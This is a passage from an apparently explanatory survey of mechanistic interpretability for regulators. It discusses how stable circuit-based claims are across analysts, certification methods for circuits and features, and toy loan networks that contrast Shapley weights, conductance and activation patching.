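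### From circuits to regulatory statements

A regulator would usually receive a statement based on a circuit, not the circuit itself, and different circuits could support the same statement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether they do. In its scenario, a firm uses a circuit to meet the EU AI Act's documentation requirements, and a second analyst repeats the work with the same model and software but different, equally defensible settings.

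Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varied seven choices. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment. The table's last column shows how often two analyses would still disagree if everyone made the same choice in that row.

| Choice | Options | Remaining disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Metric used to evaluate the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
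| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to find the circuit | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of contrasting prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the ablation methods don't use contrasting prompts, so the choices combine into 18,480 analyses. The analyses using one objective crashed because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

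A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into one of nine statements, based on whether the circuit lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. Mahale, who published the program, did not use a language model for this step because one would have added its own variation.

Two analyses picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, at 41.1%, described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Regardless of circuit size, 47.9% of the analyses placed the behaviour in the early layers and 43.6% in the late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

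As the table shows, no single rule would have fixed this. A standards body that prescribed only the ablation method or only the contrasting prompts would barely reduce the disagreement between statements, even though the interaction between the two accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size.

Mahale also wrote a version for people affected by a decision. It starts with the part of the input that mattered. Its simplest form allows only two statements, and analyses still differed 39.5% of the time.

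### A test for whether a claim is stable enough to file

Mahale proposes that a firm should file a claim based on a circuit only if enough of the defensible analyses support it. The firm would take these steps:

1. List the analytic choices and the defensible options for each, with a citation for every option.
2. Publish the program that turns circuits into statements.
3. Run the analyses and find π\*, the share that produce the most common statement.
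4. File the claim only if π\* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerated share of dissenting analyses.
5. Report π\*, the rate of disagreement and the share of analyses discarded under each option.

Suppose seven of ten analyses give "early layers" and the other three give "late layers". Then π\* is 0.7, so the claim fails even at a tolerance of 20%, which requires 0.8. The rate of disagreement, the chance that two different analyses give different statements, is 1 − (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or about 47%.

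In Mahale's experiment, π\* was 0.411, far below the 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 needed at the three tolerances set in advance. Mahale tried three levels of detail for each of the two audiences, and all six versions failed. The two-statement version came closest, at 0.729.

This test spares the regulator from deciding which settings are correct. However, a firm could pass by listing few options or making its statements vague. For example, a program that always reports "the model uses several of its layers" would score 1. Citations and published code would make such tactics easier to spot, but someone would still have to reject them. Passing also shows only that the analyses agree, and they could all share the same mistake.

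### How much the 73% figure shows

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but had not run the experiment when the paper appeared in August 2026. No results seem to have been published by early December.

The threshold rule removed 78% of the analyses that used the sufficiency metric but only 0.3% of those that used the comprehensiveness metric. As a result, 52% of the surviving claims rely on comprehensiveness, although the design assigned it to only 25% of the analyses.

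Circuit size, which followed from the seven choices, matters most. It ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the rate of disagreement falls to 27.5%. If the statement also leaves out size and names only the early, middle or late layers, the rate is 27.1%. Both rates are still above the 20% that Mahale set in advance as the mark of a serious problem, but they are far below 73%.

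The 27% figure averages two very different groups. Statements drawn from circuits with up to 2,000 connections disagreed with those from other circuits of the same size between 34% and 58% of the time. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all produced the same statement, and Mahale's counts imply that it was the most common one, "early layers, distributed". These circuits make up 87% of those that produced it. Much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers therefore comes from comparing circuits that include up to a third of the model's connections with much smaller ones.

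Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones. Overall, random circuits of matching sizes disagreed 67.7% of the time, less often than the real ones, but only because a large random circuit touches every component and so always gives the same statement. At equal sizes, random circuits disagreed 42.3% of the time and real ones 27.5%, so the real circuits do carry information about the model. For analysts looking for circuits of similar size, the equal-size figures seem a better guide than the headline figure.

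### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two different circuits could describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) present evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They built separate sets of prompts from rare and common words and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

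Circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly for words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The differences seemed to have little effect on what the circuits did. Connections found only in one band's circuits improved performance on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare-word and common-word prompts also suggested that the model represents both in the same way.

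To check that their tests could detect a real difference between circuits, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and their tests distinguished the two circuits. The tests do not cover differences between positions in the text or between internal features within a component, so a finer analysis might still find separate mechanisms.

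This is a serious objection to Mahale's study, because disagreement between statements would matter less if they were all imperfect descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale replies that the circuits in the study don't behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but nearly all of this agreement came from their similar overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015, where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

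That reply is weaker than it looks because the smallest circuits in Mahale's collection were inaccurate. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had only ten connections. If the task is to choose between two names, 51% is about what guessing would achieve. Two circuits that perform at chance will agree only by luck, so comparing them can't show whether the model has one mechanism or several. Makou and colleagues' circuits were mostly much more accurate, and all those from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A fairer comparison would apply their transfer and swapping tests to the accurate circuits in Mahale's collection.

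The dispute may not matter much to a regulator, though. If the circuits reflect different mechanisms, the analysts disagree about how the model works. If they reflect the same mechanism, "early layers" and "late layers" are two labels for it, and the circuit's location is not worth including in a filing.

Many researchers list particular connections in a circuit but test it with every outgoing connection of the chosen components left intact. Makou and colleagues also found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with testing only the listed connections. They recommend testing exactly what the circuit specifies, repeating the extraction, and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

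### Claims that experiments can certify

Several papers from 2026 try to replace such scores with guarantees. The broadest is by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, who ask which claims about a model's internals a limited number of experiments can establish. Their answer depends on a quantity they call D\*. It measures how much information an average experiment gives for telling the actual model apart from the most similar model for which the claim is false. If α is the acceptable risk of certifying a false claim, a method that is sure to certify the true claim needs on average at least

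ln(1/α) / D\*

experiments. With a 5% risk and a D\* of 0.1, that is about 30. If D\* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. This can happen when an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, because two networks can behave identically and differ inside.

He and colleagues mostly certify modest claims of the form "some set of at most k attention heads carries the answer". To test a set of heads, they patch in its activity from another prompt. The set passes if the model switches to that prompt's answer more often than a chosen threshold, such as 90% of the time. They tested 223 such claims on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. They predicted in advance how many interventions each claim would need, and 89% of the certified claims fell within the predicted range.

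Claims of this form avoid much of the non-uniqueness problem because they can be true of more than one set of heads, so two analysts can certify different sets and both be right. The claim that no smaller set is enough is stronger and takes more work to establish, because the analyst has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

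A strict enough criterion can also produce a unique answer. He and colleagues tested five models with GPT-2 small's design that differed only in their random training seed. In each, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold on the indirect object task. Two analysts looking for the smallest passing set in the same model would have named the same pair. In GPT-2 small, no pair passed and the smallest set had three heads, so a circuit certified for one model may not hold for another with almost the same accuracy. These results cover only the heads that carry the answer at the last word of the prompt.

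They also show that measuring a circuit on a batch of prompts and accepting the result is unreliable. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point were accepted 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they were still accepted 16% of the time.

Other guarantees cover particular sources of variation, such as the choice of examples. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a discovery program on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that it selects consistently. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these components would still be chosen if a limited number of examples were added, deleted or replaced. For the indirect object task, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was just as accurate.

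In the default setting for images, the guarantee covers a change to only one example, although larger collections allow up to 59. It doesn't cover a change of metric or ablation, which were among the choices Mahale varied. A stable circuit can also be unfaithful to the model. On one set of difficult photographs, the full image model was right 7% of the time and Anani and colleagues' certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A circuit that classifies a photograph correctly when the model does not is a poor explanation of the model's mistake. Anani and colleagues present the result as a success, and it may be one for finding the parts of a network that respond to a concept.

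Hadad and colleagues check faithfulness directly by joining a copy of the circuit to the full network and using verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other. The proof covers every input in a continuous range, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. A related proof covers every value that the removed components could take over such a range, which partly addresses the ablation problem. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input made circuits unfaithful when researchers had checked them only on samples.

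They also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In the loan model, parts 1, 2 and 3 form a circuit that fails if any one part is removed, yet works if parts 2 and 3 are both removed. Parts 2 and 4 pass a stricter test, since no smaller selection from them works, but part 1 alone is an even smaller working circuit. Two analysts could therefore each report a "minimal" circuit and mean different things. The method's main drawback is that, according to Anani and colleagues, its reliance on exact verification restricts it to small models and simple image datasets.

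### Guarantees for internal features

Attribution graphs raise a further problem because they depend on the internal features of a replacement network, and which features are active can change when the input is reworded. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested this in five families of open models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after each change of wording. Replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the average overlap to between 37% and 79%, depending on the model and the type of replacement network, and having a language model rephrase the sentence could reduce it to between 13% and 54%. In one example, features related to growing a pathogen gave way to features related to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let a dangerous request through.

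Some of this change comes from the model itself. GPT-2's predicted next word changed for 21% of single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the gap between a replacement network and the original. Training one GPT-2 replacement to keep this limit low reduced it by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording.

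*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which the model, and not the analyst's procedure, determines the recovered features. The hardest condition to meet is that whatever a feature becomes one layer later must still be expressible in terms of the same set of features. Ordinary training of a replacement network does not ensure this.

### Proposals for disclosure and review

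*Position* (2026) asks researchers to state in their papers the assumptions behind any causal claim. For activation patching, these include that the chosen components account for every route by which the model produces the behaviour, that patching doesn't activate a normally inactive route, and that the metric captures the property of interest. The original indirect object paper did not state the first of these. A second analyst would know what to test if the assumptions were stated, although stating them would not make them true.

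*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues propose continuous review after publication, on a shared platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a full paper. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines for auditors, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

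The idea is plausible, since medicine and biology have comparable reporting standards. But it is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should rely on such a system until it has been tested in practice. They also warn against treating guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. The platform would work best for open models, whose internals outside researchers can access.

### Applying the filing test to feature weights

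Mahale's formula could also be applied to feature attributions. An auditor could list the defensible settings, such as the baseline, the kernel width and the version of Shapley values, turn each result into a statement, and count how many settings give the same statement. For the bank that refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debt, the weight of the missed payment ranged from 0 to 0.5 depending on the method and settings, so "the missed payment accounts for half of the score" would probably fail. But the two problems always had equal weights, so "both problems counted equally" would pass.

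Some existing studies come close to this test. Caraker and colleagues measured how often a refused applicant's top reason changed when they retrained the model, whereas Mahale kept the model fixed and varied the analysis. Patel also kept the model fixed, but varied only how the data recorded age. A 2025 paper by Anani and colleagues certifies feature attributions for individual pixels using randomised smoothing, the technique behind their certified circuits. These certificates cover small changes to the image, but not a second analyst's choice of method.

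Feature weights have one advantage in such a test. Two analysts who agree on the model, the output, the baseline and the definition of an absent feature will get the same Shapley values if they compute them exactly. They could still find different circuits that pass, even after agreeing on an ablation, a metric and a threshold.

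## Whether the two explanations can be combined into one account

A bank could explain the same refusal to an auditor with both a list of feature weights and a circuit, and the two could seem to contradict each other even though neither contained a mistake. Researchers can partly combine them for a single decision by tracing the credit each input feature receives through the components that passed it on, and putting the result in one table. But the table has the same limits as the feature weights, and its numbers match a circuit's only if both analyses measured the same thing.

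### Two networks that make the same decisions

The first bank refuses anyone who has a missed payment or high debt. Let M be 1 if the applicant has a missed payment and 0 otherwise, and define D the same way for high debt. Two small networks, each with two internal units, h₁ and h₂, can compute this rule. Both use ReLU, a common non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

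- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(M + D), h₂ = ReLU(M + D − 1), output = h₁ − h₂
- Network B: h₁ = ReLU(M), h₂ = ReLU(D − M), output = h₁ + h₂

An output of 1 means refusal and 0 means approval.

| Applicant's problems | Network A: h₁, h₂ | Network B: h₁, h₂ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| High debt only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

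The models give the same output for every possible applicant, so their Shapley weights are also the same. For an applicant with both problems, compared with one who has neither, each problem gets a weight of 0.5. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make the same point about LIME in *Causal Abstraction*. Its ability to explain any model is usually considered an advantage, but it also means that models that behave identically get the same explanation even if their internals differ.

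The two networks work quite differently inside. In Network A, h₁ counts the applicant's problems, and h₂ removes the excess when there are two. Its units have the same activities for an applicant with only a missed payment as for one with only high debt, so the rest of the network gets no information about which problem the applicant had. Network B checks for a missed payment first, and h₂ responds to debt only if there isn't one. Its units have the same activities for an applicant with only a missed payment as for one with both problems.

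### Opposite results from the same network

Suppose Network B refuses an applicant with both problems. If an engineer sets h₁ to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, which overturns the refusal. This doesn't prove that the missed payment caused the refusal, even though h₁ is just a copy of M. If the engineer leaves the network unchanged and instead changes M to 0 on the application, the network still refuses the loan.

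Both findings are true. When the engineer sets h₁ to 0, h₂ still receives the original M of 1, so D − M is 0 and h₂ stays at 0. When the colleague sets M to 0, the change reaches both units. h₁ falls to 0, but D − M rises to 1, so h₂ takes over and the output stays at 1. The engineer has shown that this refusal went through h₁, while the colleague has shown what the applicant needs to know, that the bank would have refused them even with a clean payment record.

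An analyst can reconcile the two results by changing M separately in each unit's input. The table shows the results of doing this for each problem in each network, always starting from the applicant who has both problems.

| Network | Problem cleared | Change through h₁ | Change through h₂ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missed payment | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| A | High debt | −1 | +1 | 0 |
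| B | Missed payment | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | High debt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Network A, clearing either problem has two effects that cancel out. In Network B, clearing the debt has no effect on either unit, because the missed payment has already switched h₂ off. Following a change in the application through the components like this is one way to combine the two explanations. The changes in the units add up to the change in the output here because each network's output is a sum or difference of its two units. They might not in a network where later components combine the units in more complicated ways.

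Large networks can compensate for ablations as well as for changes to the input, as the backup heads in the indirect object circuit did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the amount of compensation varies between inputs. The measured effect of an ablation therefore combines what the component was doing with how the rest of the network reacted. The paper compares this to experiments on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

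### Following credit through a layer

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended Integrated Gradients to internal units with a quantity they call conductance. Integrated Gradients averages the output's gradient for each input along the line from the baseline to the actual case. If every route from the inputs to the output passes through a given layer, the chain rule of calculus splits each of these gradients into one part per unit in that layer:

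∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ).

The second factor is how fast input i changes unit j, and the first is how fast unit j changes the output. Putting one of these parts into the Integrated Gradients formula gives the credit that input i receives through unit j:

Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα,

with both gradients measured at the point x′ + α(x − x′).

In Network A, the straight line runs from the baseline applicant, who has neither problem, to the applicant with both. Along this line, M and D both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The unit h₁ equals 2α and always rises by 1 for each unit of M. The output rises by 1 for each unit of h₁, so M gets a credit of 1 through h₁. The unit h₂ equals ReLU(2α − 1), which stays at 0 for the first half of the line and then rises by 1 for each unit of M. The output falls by 1 for each unit of h₂, so M's credit through h₂ is 0 over the first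 half and −1 over the second, an average of −0.5. D gets the same credits.

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| High debt | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The row totals are the Integrated Gradients weights of the two input features, and the column totals are the contributions of the two components. Both sets of totals add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. A list of feature weights contains only the last column, so it doesn't show that one component raised the score to 2 and the other lowered it.

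The table still doesn't show what would happen if the applicant cleared the missed payment. It attributes 0.5 of the score to the missed payment, but the score would stay at 1. The −0.5 for h₂ is an average over the whole line, and h₂ is inactive for half of it. The real applicant is at the end of the line, where h₂ is active and cancels the whole effect. Conductance therefore has the same limitation as the weights it divides up.

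Network B raises another problem because its gradient is undefined all along the line. M and D are equal there, so D − M is always exactly 0, the point at which ReLU changes from flat to rising. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines these methods only where the gradient exists at almost every point on the path. Network A meets this condition because it crosses such a kink only once, halfway along, and a single point does not affect an average. For Network B, software would have to choose a slope. A slope of 0 would give all the credit to the missed payment and a slope of 1 would give it all to the debt, so the table would depend on a programmer's convention. Ablation avoids the problem. Setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, and setting h₂ to 0 changes nothing because h₂ is already 0.

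### Conductance in trained networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. For each of 100 images, they removed the filters with the highest conductance until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average, and only three images needed more than ten. Some filters mattered for several labels, including one that responded to glare and another that responded to red areas.

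Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared each filter's conductance with the effect of ablating that filter alone, and found a correlation of 0.79. A simpler score, the filter's activity multiplied by its gradient, had a correlation of 0.92. They argue that the test favours the simpler score because ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. That is reasonable, but it also means the test cannot show that conductance is the better measure. Their stronger evidence comes from classifiers that could use only five filters, which were right 69% of the time with filters selected by conductance and 57% with filters selected by the simpler score.

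Conductance was slow to compute at first. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) removed much of the work. It showed that a unit's total conductance is what Integrated Gradients would give if the hidden layer were the input and the path followed the units' activities. An analyst who needs only the column totals can therefore skip the calculation for each input. The paper also notes that the totals for a layer match the effect of returning the whole layer to its baseline activity, but that this need not hold for part of a layer.

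The first bank's earlier network, for example, has one unit for the missed payment and one for high debt, and it adds their activities and caps the result at 1. Each unit has a conductance of 0.5, but ablating either one alone doesn't change the score, while ablating both lowers it by 1. Someone who used a unit's conductance to predict the effect of removing only that unit would be wrong by 0.5.

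Lundstrom and colleagues used the two-way table to find the neurons responsible for part of an explanation. In a photograph with two traffic lights, the largest Integrated Gradients weights fell mostly on and around the right-hand light. They added up the rows for the pixels around that light, ranked the neurons in one layer by the result, and removed the top 1%. The weights moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead removed the top 1% ranked by conductance for the whole image, the weights scattered and confidence fell to 0.939.

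This is good evidence that the first ranking found neurons connected with the light on the right. It also shows that the classification did not depend on them, because the network could use the other light, much as Network B can use the debt.

*EXP-CAM* (2025) combines the two explanations without dividing up credit. It trains a second network to find a small set of pixels that produces nearly the same internal activity in an image classifier as the full image. It then runs the classifier on those pixels, keeps the most influential groups of neurons in successive layers, and scores the connections between them using the classifier's connection strengths and gradients. This produces a highlighted image and a diagram of the pathways that the highlighted pixels activate. The scores are estimates of influence, so an analyst would still have to ablate the pathways to show that the classification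 depends on them.

### Tracing influence back to the words of a prompt

Attribution graphs also connect inputs to components, because the words of the prompt are at the bottom of the graph and the output is at the top. Ameisen and colleagues add up a word's influence over all its paths with a table P, which holds the unsigned share of each item's input that comes from each earlier item. P² covers the paths with two steps, P³ those with three, and so on, so the total influence is

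P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The same calculation works on the loan networks. For the applicant with both problems in Network A, h₁ contributes 2 and h₂ contributes −1, so their shares are two thirds and one third. Leaving aside the fixed −1 in h₂, each unit receives equal amounts from M and D, so each problem has an influence of one half. In Network B, only h₁ is active and its only input is M, so the missed payment has all the influence.

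For Network B, the graph assigns 100% to the missed payment and 0% to the debt, while the Shapley weights are 0.5 each. The graph correctly shows that the units' activities would have been the same without the debt. The Shapley calculation also runs the network on an applicant with only high debt, where h₂ is active, so it gives the debt credit for being enough on its own to cause a denial. Someone who saw only the graph might wrongly conclude that clearing the missed payment would get the applicant the loan.

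Ignoring signs can also mislead. In Network A, the missed payment's path through h₁ contributes 1 to the output and its path through h₂ contributes −1. These contributions cancel, which is consistent with clearing the missed payment having no effect. But a graph that ignores signs gives the missed payment half the influence.

In real attribution graphs, some of the influence on the output can't be traced back to the prompt's words, because the trace stops at the replacement network's errors. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer research model, 61% of the influence led back to words when they used their cross-layer replacement, but only 37% did for the same prompt when they used a separate replacement for each layer. A statement about how much a word mattered therefore depends partly on the tool.

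Because the graphs don't fully account for attention, they can also hide a word's influence. One prompt gave the name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model supplied the rest, "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the attention heads attended.

A second prompt mentioned visiting Aunt Sally and ended with another "Aunt". The graph traced the model's answer, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but it did not show that the model chose that name because it followed "Aunt". Replacing one "Aunt" with another word and rerunning the model would probably reveal this connection, because a change to the input can act through every route in the model, including those the graph leaves out. Simple tests on the input are therefore a useful check on a circuit.

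### Testing whether a network follows a described method

Geiger and colleagues propose a theory of causal abstraction that can describe both kinds of explanation. It treats an explanation as a small model with its own variables. The explanation is accurate if changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. In these terms, Geiger and colleagues describe LIME as a comparison between two models that each have only two variables, an input and an output. A circuit explanation adds variables between the input and the output.

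To test an account with intermediate variables, an analyst specifies which units carry each variable and which activities correspond to which values. The analyst then runs the network on one applicant, replaces those units' activities with the activities they have when it runs on another applicant, and checks whether the output matches the account's prediction. This is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

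Suppose the account is "the network counts the problems and refuses if there is at least one", and the analyst thinks h₁ in Network A carries the count. With four kinds of applicant, there are 16 possible swaps, and the account predicts 14 of them correctly (87.5%). Both failures occur when an applicant with two problems receives h₁ from an applicant with one. The output is then 1 − 1 = 0, which is an approval, but the account predicts a refusal. An account can therefore have high overall accuracy and still fail consistently in one kind of case.

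If the analyst swaps h₁ and h₂ together, the account passes all 16 tests. This is weak evidence, because replacing a whole layer carries over the other applicant's decision in any network of this kind, including Network B. In Network A, the count can be read from the units because each count has its own pair of activities. The account does not fit Network B, because the pair 1, 0 would have to stand for both one problem and two.

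In larger networks, information may be spread across many neurons, so researchers often apply a mathematical transformation to the neurons' activities before they look for a variable. The results depend on how complicated that transformation can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, transformations of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activities. Network B violates it, so no transformation could recover the count there.

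They also showed this experimentally, using flexible transformations to match the proposed algorithm with 100% accuracy on the indirect object task to language models whose connection strengths were random. Those models had learned nothing, so they could not have been following the algorithm. The smallest trained models tested also matched it, even though they could not do the task.

Allowing only linear transformations prevents this, but evidence is growing that models store some information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues do not want the theory to assume linearity, and would treat each choice of transformation as a hypothesis to test. Sutter and colleagues reply that without such an assumption there is no principled way to decide how complex the transformations may be. They also found that simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. An analyst could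 therefore partly address the problem by repeating the test on an untrained copy of the model and discounting any account that fits the copy just as well.

### What has to match before the results can agree

The two explanations can be combined only if they explain the same output. The indirect object circuit explains the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If an analyst instead computed word weights for the probability of "Mary", the words "gave a drink to" would probably get a large weight, because they make a person's name likely. But they may raise both logits by about the same amount, and so have little effect on the difference. The two explanations would then seem to conflict over the phrase because they explain different numbers.

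They also need the same baseline. If the baseline applicant has no problems, each component's matching baseline is its activity when the network runs on that applicant. Many circuit studies use average activity instead. In Network A, if the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average of h₁ is 1. For the applicant with both problems, replacing h₁ with its average lowers the output by 1, while replacing it with its activity for the baseline applicant lowers the output by 2. Using the average also reduces the total to explain from 1 to 0.25, because the average score is 0.75.

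Interactions need separate treatment, because equal sharing hides them. For two yes/no features, the interaction is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

The first bank refuses anyone with either problem, so each problem adds 1 when it is the only one, and the interaction is −1. The second bank refuses only people with both problems, so neither adds anything alone, and the interaction is +1. The Shapley weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at both banks, but an applicant who received the two separate effects and the interaction could tell the banks apart. With 20 features, however, there are 190 possible pairs, and larger combinations can matter too.

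An interaction does not always have its own component. In Network A it does, since h₂ is active only when both problems are present and lowers the output by 1. In Network B, h₂ combines the effect of debt with the interaction. An analyst who found an interaction in the outputs and then searched for the unit responsible would therefore find it in Network A but not in Network B.

Finally, the name of a component needs its own test, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the component is called. In Network B, h₂ is active for applicants who have only high debt and inactive for those with a missed payment, whether or not they also have high debt. The correct label is therefore "high debt without a missed payment". To an analyst who studied only applicants with one problem each, "high debt" would seem a good label. An auditor using that label would see h₂ inactive for an applicant with both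 problems and wrongly believe that the network had failed to detect the debt.

Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what operation it performs. They recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and working out what else it implies, including which quantities should stay the same.

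### One family of techniques

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the attribution of outputs to input features, training examples and components as a single field, because the techniques overlap so much. The table pairs some of the methods.

| Technique | Used on input features | Used on components |
|---|---|---|
| Change something and measure the effect | Covering part of an image | Activation patching |
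| Average over combinations | SHAP | Neuron Shapley |
| Multiply a gradient by a value or a change | Gradient × input | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear approximation | LIME | COAR, which predicts the effect of removing several components by adding up a score for each |

Conductance supports Zhang and colleagues' argument because it applies one formula to both inputs and components. The comparison also reveals gaps. For example, Integrated Hessians extends Integrated Gradients to interactions between input features, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying similar second-order methods on components, which would help with the interactions problem.

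The paper also discusses an opposing view, that these fields have different aims and have benefited from developing separately. For instance, someone choosing a feature attribution might want to compare it with a readable model, while someone scoring components might compare the scores with methods for shrinking a network. The paper's classification also leaves out some methods, including sparse autoencoders.

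A more serious objection is that the same technique can be used to answer different questions. In Network B, setting M to 0 and setting h₁ to 0 are the same operation applied in two places, but only one overturns the refusal. Zhang and colleagues accept that the results can differ, and describe a case in which feature attribution gives no sign that a model relies on sensitive features while component attribution uncovers neurons that encode biased patterns. They see this as a reason to use both. An auditor would still have to check whether those neurons affect decisions, because research cited by Hu and colleagues shows that models can encode properties of language that their task does not require.

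### Different levels for different questions

Another position is that both explanations can be correct because they describe the model at different levels. Geiger and colleagues borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that a system's algorithm can be described at a level between its physical details and its observable behaviour. They also discuss a philosophical example about how much detail to give. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at scarlet.

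For a refused applicant, "you had at least one of these two problems" is the right level of detail. It is true under either network, and it implies that the applicant must clear both. The activity of h₁ would be as unhelpful as the word "crimson". An engineer who wants to change how the network treats debt needs to know the activity of the units, because debt goes through both units in Network A and only one in Network B.

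Some recent work assumes this division. *Mechanist* (2026) lists SHAP as evidence about inputs that complements methods for studying internal mechanisms, and asks researchers to report SHAP's approximation error and the computation it requires with the results. Sawant and Krejčí warn that a saliency map may show what a model is sensitive to without explaining the mechanism.

The weakness of this position is that an analyst can excuse almost any conflict between a circuit and a set of weights by claiming that they belong to different levels. Hu and colleagues offer a stricter version, in which the level is itself a hypothesis. If one neuron seems to carry some information, the researcher should test whether that information can still be recovered from the other neurons alone. If a pattern across many neurons seems important, the researcher should test whether a few components are enough.

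They also suggest looking for the level of description that stays stable when conditions change. In studies they cite, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, although its components changed. In another study, separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features but similar overall patterns of activity. When a firm updates its model, a description of the algorithm may therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of components.

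### Whether a mechanism is the fuller explanation

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explanations of how a system works as a whole deserve much more attention. They think most research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy that matches one method to one audience and one task. They accept that this has produced useful tools, such as LIME, which can help people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactuals, which can show people how to get a different decision. But they argue that no number of such explanations will show how a system's parts work together, which people need to understand to predict its behaviour in new situations.

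One proposal is to study a trained network the way biologists study an organism. Researchers would break its behaviour down into simpler functions, find the parts that carry out each one, and test those parts by experiment.

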